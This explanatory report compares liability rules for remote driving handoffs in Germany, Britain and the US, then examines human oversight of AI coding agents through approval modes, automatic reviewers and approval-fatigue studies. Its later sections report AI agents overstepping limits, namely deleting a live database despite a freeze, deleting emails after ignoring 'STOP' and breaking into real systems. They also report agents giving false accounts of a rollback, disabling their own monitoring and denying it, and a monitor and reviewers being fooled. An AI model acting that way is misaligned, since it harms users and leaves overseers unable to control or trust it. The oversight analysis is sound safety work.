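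In Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), people working with a delivery robot blamed it more, and themselves and each other less, when it was more autonomous. Calling a robot "autonomous" might therefore protect its operator from some unfair blame, but it could also draw attention away from its designers.

Reading a short story is very different from judging a real death, and participants who know exactly who made which mistake have better information than most newspaper readers. An experiment that more closely resembled a handoff would keep the collision the same and vary only how long the operator had been in control, from two seconds to a minute. If people blamed the operator equally in every case, that would be good evidence that they were judging who held the controls and overlooking what she had time to do.

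## How the law assigns liability for remote operation

Someone injured by a driverless car has bills to pay whether or not anyone is to blame. The law can therefore require a person or company to compensate the victim even if they did nothing wrong, which lawyers call *strict liability*. Punishment for dangerous driving is a separate matter, but both compensation and punishment may depend on who was driving, and a handoff between a remote human and the software can change that within seconds.

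Germany has had rules for driverless cars and their remote staff since 2021. The United Kingdom passed its own in 2024, but the central parts were not yet in force in June 2026. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), allows a car to drive with nobody at the wheel in an area the authorities have approved. The car's owner or operating company must ensure that a *technical supervisor* is available. This must be a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres.

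The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If a lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop, suggest ways to continue and send her the data she needs to judge them. She must approve a manoeuvre if she can assess it from the data and it would not endanger traffic. If the car cannot handle the situation for some other reason, she can specify a manoeuvre herself, which the car then carries out.

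American companies promised Senator Markey that their software would refuse dangerous advice, and German law requires cars to be able to do so. The car must be able to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. Germany also defines a minimal risk condition more strictly than SAE International does, because the car must stop in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights. A stop in a live lane could still qualify if the car could not reach anywhere safer.

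Under German law, nobody is legally the driver of such a car, so an injured person claims against its *keeper*, which for a robotaxi is normally the company that runs it. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, sets out the rules in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). The keeper is strictly liable for harm the vehicle causes in operation, except in cases of force majeure, such as a natural disaster. A software fault does not normally count as force majeure. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Strict liability for injuries is capped at €10 million when an automated system was driving, twice the usual limit.

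German law holds a technical supervisor liable only if the victim shows that she deliberately or carelessly breached her duties. But it presumes that a driver was at fault unless he proves that he took proper care. The lighter rule seems fair for a supervisor who responds to the car's alerts and sees only the data it sends.

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules. In April 2026 Germany's vehicle authority told the parliament's research service that no vehicle in the country held an operating permit for level 4, the level at which a car can reach a safe stop without human help. Companies were running driverless cars and buses there only in trials.

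### Germany's remote driver

Germany has separate rules for remote driving, set out in the transport ministry's (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and covers cars, buses and lorries. A remote operator is the legal driver while she is steering the vehicle or is required to steer it.

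Under German law, a remote driver must be in Germany, work for the vehicle's keeper and drive only one vehicle at a time. She must have held a European licence for at least three years and been trained in taking control and giving it back. The vehicle's insurance must cover her liability. Because she counts as a driver, she faces a presumption of fault that does not apply to a technical supervisor.

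Who counts as the driver during a faulty handoff could depend on the words "has to steer". In the invented log of the delivery robot's accident, the operator let go of the joystick 1.4 seconds before the policy began to steer. If the robot had been a car, a court might find that she was still the driver during that gap, because nothing had yet relieved her of the task. She could rebut the presumption of fault by showing that she had followed the procedure and that the engineers had designed the gap, but she would need the log, which her employer holds.

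The ordinance also sets a limit on delay. The time from camera to screen and the time from the remote driver's controls to the vehicle's steering or brakes may together total 0.2 seconds. If the total is higher, the remote driver has to slow down until the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds:

reduced speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

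A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h if the delay is 0.25 seconds. The driver's screen must show the measured delay and the distance the vehicle needs to stop. Each keeper must also have independent researchers study how remote driving affects traffic and remote drivers. The ordinance expires on 30 November 2030, so the government can use these findings when it decides what should replace it.

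### The person in the driving seat in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is only partly in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026) reports that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. On 12 June, the official online text still marked the rest of the scheme described here as "prospective" (not yet in force).

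Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car with a remote assistant who waits for questions would meet the monitoring condition. But a car that was safe only while an employee watched its video with a finger on a stop button would fail it, and could not be authorised as a self-driving car.

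For each authorised car, a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* would have general responsibility for keeping the car up to the required standard. On any journey where, at some point, no one in the vehicle is controlling it, a *licensed operator* would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator's duty should therefore continue if a remote driver takes over for part of the journey.

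Some authorised cars will have a person in the driving seat who can take over. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself. Users-in-charge are not criminally liable for how the car drives, with some exceptions (part 2).

The car may ask the user-in-charge to take control, which the Act calls a *transition demand*. The government must set requirements meant to ensure that:

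- anyone who may legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the person has long enough to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another alert when the time runs out, and deals safely with a person who has not taken over.

A two-second warning like the one in the invented bicycle accident would probably fail the second requirement. But the Act provides for transition demands only to a person in the car, so a remote operator has no equivalent right to a warning. Ministers could add one through the rules for licensed operators, and they have good reason to, since a remote operator usually knows less about the scene than someone who has been sitting in the car.

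Under German law, a person in the driving seat who switches on a level 3 system remains the legal driver, even while looking away from the road. A level 3 system drives by itself but may ask the person to take over.

| Stage of the handoff | Germany | United Kingdom, once the rules are in force |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving | The person is the driver but may look away | The person is the user-in-charge |
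| The car has asked for a takeover | The driver must take over without delay | The person remains user-in-charge until they take control, and must have time to prepare |
| The person is steering | The person is the driver | The person is the driver |

The British rule better protects people from prosecution when they rely on the car as its makers intended. It would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber test operator in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road.

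39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that an earlier British Act, from 2018, makes the insurer directly liable to people who suffer losses in an accident caused by an automated vehicle "when driving itself". These provisions have been in force since April 2021. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault, and can recover what it paid from whoever was responsible for the accident. The 2018 Act did not otherwise change when a driver or manufacturer is liable.

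### The United States

The US federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while the states make most of the law on who pays after a crash. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026, the office announced that he was preparing a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey also urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, citing unresolved problems of accountability (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, letter to NHTSA).

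NHTSA has focused on the cars themselves. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would develop requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure their performance. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), officials want to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The agency has also proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

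Tests of this kind could miss problems with remote assistance. A car might handle every test junction by itself and still follow a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus. NHTSA could check for this by including deliberately wrong advice in the tests.

NHTSA has separately asked for comments on interim guidance for automated vehicles. NACTO, an association of American city transport departments, recommended in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that the guidance include expectations for remote assistance. In late October the US Department of Transportation was still working on new federal rules for automated vehicles, including trucks (Garner-Bunch, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, 2026).

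State rules can regulate remote staff without assigning liability. California's 30-second limit for answering first responders, for example, does not determine whom an injured pedestrian can sue. Victims in the United States generally have to prove negligence or a product defect. They can ask a court to order the company to hand over its records, but such a lawsuit can easily cost more than the compensation for a minor injury.

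### When the software is at fault

In Europe, an insurer that has paid a victim may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The German parliament's research service reports that such claims often fail. The insurer has to prove a specific fault in very complex software, and it has limited access to the data.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make this easier. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software, but the new one expressly defines software as a product. It is also meant to lighten the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.

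The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Germany's bill was still a ministry draft in late May. For years to come, two similar robotaxis could have the same accident under different rules because one was placed on the market before the deadline and the other after it.

It is less clear whether the directive would treat a human remote assistant's wrong answer as a product defect. A claimant would have a better chance of showing that the software was defective for following that answer.

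The EU's AI Act instead tries to prevent harm by requiring that people can oversee high-risk AI systems. The research service cites legal commentary that puts automated driving in this category, which carries strict duties to document how the system works. However, the Act also amends the EU's separate regulations on vehicle approval, and its effect on cars depends largely on how officials update those regulations. Documentation and human oversight do not entitle a victim to compensation, though the documents could help prove a defect.

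### One crash under two laws

Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a van in a narrow street. The software cannot determine whether the van is parked. A remote assistant looks at the pictures, decides the van is parked, and sends the taxi a path around it. But the van has stopped to let a pedestrian cross. He steps out from in front of it as the taxi goes past, and the taxi hits him and breaks his leg.

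In Germany, if the assistant is the taxi's technical supervisor, the pedestrian claims from the keeper's insurer. He has to show only that the taxi injured him and what the injury cost, so he does not need to know that there was an assistant.

If the whole of the 2024 Act is in force in Britain and the taxi is authorised, the pedestrian claims from the taxi's insurer under the 2018 Act. He has to show that the taxi caused the accident while driving itself. It was driving itself, because the assistant supplied only a path. In both countries he gets compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

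The legal results differ if the remote person had more control. She might have steered the taxi past the van herself, or steered it part of the way and let go, with the taxi hitting the pedestrian before the software took over.

| What the remote person did | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a path, which the taxi drove | The keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault | The insurer pays without proof of fault |
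| Steered the taxi | The keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault, and the law presumes the remote driver at fault | The pedestrian probably has to prove negligence |
| Let go before the software took over | The keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault | The insurer could dispute that the taxi was "driving itself" |

An injured pedestrian may be unable to tell these three accidents apart, but in Britain his claim may depend on which one happened, and the best evidence is a log that belongs to the company. The German rule is better for people injured in handoff accidents because their basic claim does not depend on who was in control. Britain could get the same result by making the insurer liable for any injury the taxi causes on a journey with nobody in charge inside it, whether a remote human or the software is steering.

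The German pedestrian would need to know more to hold the assistant liable as well. The Road Traffic Act gives him a right to data that he needs for his claim. The keeper must store when supervisors approved manoeuvres, all commands and information sent to the car, the connection delay and the software version. The pedestrian could therefore prove that the assistant sent the path, and when.

The list does not include the pictures on her screen. If his feet were visible under the van, she was probably careless, but if the van hid him completely, she may have made a reasonable mistake. The British Act would let the government require companies to share information with public authorities and with businesses such as insurers, but it does not mention victims, who might have to rely on an insurer or a court to get the information.

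The insurers in both countries would still have to decide whom to pursue. In Britain, the wrong advice might be a failure by the licensed operator, which is responsible for responding to problems on the journey. But the taxi also drove into a pedestrian, which suggests it may no longer have met the standard that the authorised self-driving entity must maintain. The distinction matters mainly when different companies hold the two roles, because each then has a reason to blame the other.

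In Germany, the insurer could argue that the taxi should have refused the path, since the law requires it to be able to reject a manoeuvre that would endanger someone. The manufacturer might reply that the van hid the pedestrian from the taxi's sensors as well, so no check could have detected him in time. To answer that, the insurer would need the raw sensor data from the seconds before the crash. The keeper doesn't have to store this data either, and the manufacturer may have the only copy.

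## Handing control between people and software agents

The policy in a software agent is usually a large language model, which chooses each step for other software to carry out. A person working with one of these agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of commands in a day, while a remote assistant who sends a taxi around a stopped van makes a single decision about one street.

Programmers were the first to use such agents on a large scale. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined about a million actions by its customers' agents and found that nearly half were in software engineering. Most published evidence about these handoffs therefore comes from coding, where people can run the code to see whether it works. That evidence may apply less well to medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise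 as doing it.

### How control passes

Developers limit a coding agent in two ways. A *sandbox* restricts the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach, much as a motion limit keeps a robot arm inside a boundary. An approval rule determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has both. By default, it has no network access and can typically change only the files in the current project, according to *Agent approvals & security*. Users can set Codex to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never to ask.

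Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has several modes. Anthropic describes these five, among others, in its documentation:

| Mode | What the agent can do without a check | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing | The user |
| Accept edits | Also change files in the project | The user |
| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan | The user, who accepts or rejects the plan |
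| Auto | Read files and change files in the project | Mostly a second AI model |
| Bypass | Almost anything | Nobody |

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new interactive sessions in Claude Code. In this mode, a second model blocks actions that look destructive or that could send data to outsiders, and the agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

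Codex offers a similar reviewer, which can also overrule the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user can explicitly override a denial, but the reviewer may deny the action again if its rules do not let users override that kind of denial. A company can write part of those rules for its staff, which gives its administrators final authority even though they may never deal with the user or the agent.

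A plan-only mode moves the handoff earlier, before the agent has changed anything. In Claude Code, accepting a plan also switches the agent to another mode, so the user decides at the same time what the agent will do and how closely anyone will check it.

Users can also interrupt an agent and do the next step themselves. For example, an agent that operates a web browser might pause at a login page so the user can type a password. When the user hands the browser back, the agent has to check which page is open, just as driving software has to reassess the road after a remote driver has been in control.

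An agent that works through a user's accounts often inherits the user's permissions. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy her calendar, and the same login gives access to her email. The agent is now able to email her clients, although she gave it authority only over her appointments. The engineers' rule that authority should not exceed ability does not prevent this, because the agent's ability exceeds its authority.

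Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent gives part of its task to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the task can still be compared with the user's request, and reviews the work when the second agent returns it.

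### What users do with these controls

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

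Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes users missed.

In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and in 35 percent of all these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches. This pattern may have since changed, because auto mode encourages the model to continue without asking clarifying questions.

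Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts for individual commands but rejected 39 percent of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has almost no checks.

### Whether more approvals make people careless

The simplest response to a risky agent is to make it ask for human approval more often. Critics object that people who answer many routine requests stop reading them, so their approval provides someone to blame but little protection.

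Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command when a coding agent asked for permission to run it. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through the session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6 percent), while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). People blocked about 17 percent of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

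Requiring approval from both the automatic check and the testers would have helped very little. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a customer database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. The decline during sessions fits the objection well, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

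Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

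Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the safeguards. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some OpenAI staff switched to full access, while others wrote rules allowing every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to run.

An illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI suggests why people stop reading approval requests. Of the actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer denied seven of the 720. A person who approved them all without looking would have agreed with the reviewer 99 percent of the time, so they would rarely have learned from experience to be more careful. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other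 three.

One reply to the objection is therefore to ask people less often and rely on sandboxes and automatic reviewers for the other actions, but these reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that its automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these cases, the check had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Trębacz and colleagues found that people could mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

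Another reply is to keep human approval for a short list of actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, and should look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence supports this for routine commands. The argument is less convincing for deleting a live database, because even an attentive user who notices a second later is too late to stop it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

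### Instructions that were lost or ignored

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

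Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and announced a planning-only mode. Tom's Hardware reported that the freeze command should also work properly in future. These changes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction to the agent, with nothing technical enforcing it. If so, Lemkin had reason to believe the system was in a mode that didn't exist.

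In the second case, the instruction seems to have disappeared. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the record of a conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

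The agent began deleting emails. Yue messaged it from her phone for about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it. She was not entirely sure of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one.

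Whatever the cause, she could stop the agent remotely only by sending it another message, which would work only if the policy acted on it. The surgical camera that responds to a spoken "stop" has the same limitation.

### A false belief about the setting

It is usually a person who loses track of a machine's mode, but a policy can also be wrong about its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error by the people who set up the tests had left them connected to the real internet.

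In July, after finding the first three incidents, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. It later concluded that the models had tended to misread or disregard strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

The models responded differently to that evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the internet, then corrected itself and stopped. The researchers were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. They re-ran it from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the systems were real, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

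These incidents happened partly because there was no handoff rule. None of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack, and nobody had to confirm the target before the models began. The people who connected the test to the internet deserve some of the blame, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models' training was also at fault, because they kept going despite the evidence.

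### Disputed authority

In December 2025 an interruption affected a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. An unnamed source told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

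Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's article). Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* says that the agent inherited those permissions, so the usual requirement for several people to approve a major change did not apply.

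Both accounts can be true. The misconfigured role explains how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same permissions could have typed the same command, as Amazon says, but might have hesitated. "User error" also doesn't specify which user. It could mean the engineer who let the agent work alone or the person who set up the role, who may never have expected an agent to use it.

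In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Rules that carry over from robots

The human agent in the Austin school bus case had to judge a scene from pictures, and her wrong answer sent the car past the bus. The rule that a system should ask questions the person can answer applies equally to software agents. A prompt that displays a long command and asks for permission requires the user to read code. A prompt such as "This will permanently delete 214 emails from before 15 February. Continue?" asks about something the user knows. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with questions about what an agent is going to do. It does not prove this, because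 users may reject a plan over a matter of taste when they would have no reason to refuse the individual commands.

*The mode should be stored outside the agent's memory.* The delivery robot's modes are stored in the software that passes control back and forth, so the policy cannot lose them. Yue's instruction was only part of a conversation. Anthropic warns that Claude Code has the same weakness, because its automatic check finds limits such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation, and compaction can remove them. For a firm guarantee, the user has to write a rule in the settings that blocks the action. OpenAI says it enforces some of its own limits on Codex through centrally managed configuration files. A rule against one command may still not cover another with the same effect. Removing the agent's access to the live database, roughly as Replit did, is safer.

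*Every transfer of control should be confirmed, including a change of mode.* At Nogales, a lever that had controlled a camera shut off an aircraft's fuel when control moved between consoles. Claude Code has a milder version of this problem. The same key combination leaves plan mode if no question is on the screen but approves the plan if the approval question is open, so a user who wants to leave plan mode could start the agent editing by mistake.

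Anthropic explains that Claude Code's plan mode does not block edits in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but an edit would go through without a prompt. Users would be safer if the display showed whether the software enforces the ban on edits or the model has only been instructed to follow it. Claude Code does handle one transfer well. If the user changes mode during an automatic check, the software discards any approval that the new mode would not have relied on, and either asks the user or refuses the action.

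*Staffing should allow for many agents asking at once.* During the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of cars needed answers at the same time. Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each take 100 actions an hour. At the rate in OpenAI's illustration, three questions per 10,000 actions, they would send people 15 questions an hour. One person could answer these in half an hour, at two minutes each. If the company's login service then fails and every agent asks what to do, that person has nearly 17 hours of work. It would be better to let the person answer once for all 500.

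There seem to be no published measurements of such queues for software agents, but developers have begun to decide what happens if nobody answers. When a command would delete an important folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code in auto mode asks the user in the terminal and refuses the command if there is no response within two minutes. Any keypress stops the countdown. Refusing is a sensible default here because leaving a folder in place rarely hurts anyone, whereas a car that waits in a junction blocks other people.

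*Logs should show who authorised what.* The robot's handoff record showed who was steering at each moment. An agent's record also has to show which permission it relied on, since an agent may act on a misunderstanding long after the user has left. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent deleted copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on one computer. A log that placed the request beside the deletion would make the mismatch obvious.

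The log should also distinguish approval by a person from approval by an automatic check, and record the agent under its own identity. If an agent works under an engineer's name, the log could make it look as though the engineer typed the deletion command. Users can help by giving narrow permissions. Claude Code's check is supposed to require a user to name the specific thing at risk, and an approval normally covers one action.

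*Nobody should be given responsibility without the means to act.* The remote operator with a one-second delay could not prevent the cyclist's fall, and Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. Anyone who supervises an agent needs a stop control that works from where they are, regardless of what the model does. They also need time to read the prompts. Anthropic's testers had the authority to block dangerous commands, but after 50 prompts they caught only about one in 20.

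The first time someone uses bypass mode interactively, Claude Code displays a warning with a prompt to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. This is reasonable if the user understands the choice and follows Anthropic's advice to use the mode only in an isolated environment. But later sessions skip the warning, and an organisation can record the acceptance in its settings, so an employee might work in a mode whose risks somebody else accepted. In that case, whoever accepted the risks should answer for the consequences.

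### Where the comparison fails

Agents can act much faster than people can follow. Yue sent four messages in three minutes, and the agent kept issuing commands between them. This speed makes interruption less useful, since a user has to notice a problem before stopping it. But an agent, unlike a robotaxi in traffic, can usually wait between commands without getting in anyone's way. Requiring approval before an action is therefore more practical for agents than for moving vehicles, as long as developers reserve it for actions that justify the delay.

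A company can run many copies of the same model, and one employee may supervise several of them at once. The copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs with Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. Two human remote assistants looking at the same pictures may both be wrong, but they have different training and experience. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems, although its narrower task should help.

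An agent may also have no equivalent of a minimal risk condition. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops it halfway, neither database is complete, and a shop that uses either one will lose orders. Engineers can often prevent this by grouping changes so that all of them take effect or none does. This doesn't work for emails, because if someone stops the agent after it has sent 200 of 400, nobody can unsend those 200.

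Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it examined were irreversible. The share sounds small, but a long task contains many actions. If each of 100 actions had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one was irreversible would be:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many tasks will have none and others will have several. Before starting a task, an agent could list its irreversible steps and the points where someone can safely stop it. The user would then know when a late interruption might make things worse.

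The agent itself must also be able to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A robot that cannot continue can at least stand still and call someone. Developers should give agents a reliable way to hand back unfinished tasks, and should not treat every unfinished task as a failure.

The last difference is that a robot's log records measurements, even if its sensors are sometimes wrong, while an agent's account of what happened is generated when someone asks for it and may be false. Lemkin could have given up on his data if he had believed what Replit's agent wrote about the rollback. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than that advice.

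The reasoning a model writes while it works is useful but not fully reliable. Anthropic tested newer monitoring software that reads this reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. For this reason, Claude Code's automatic check normally leaves out the agent's explanations and judges its actions against what the user asked for. Investigators should likewise start from the commands and their effects wherever they can.

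Investigators can return a model to a point in the record, change one piece of evidence and run it again, which they can't do with a human operator. Anthropic did this with a research model that had stopped an attack after identifying its target as real. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.
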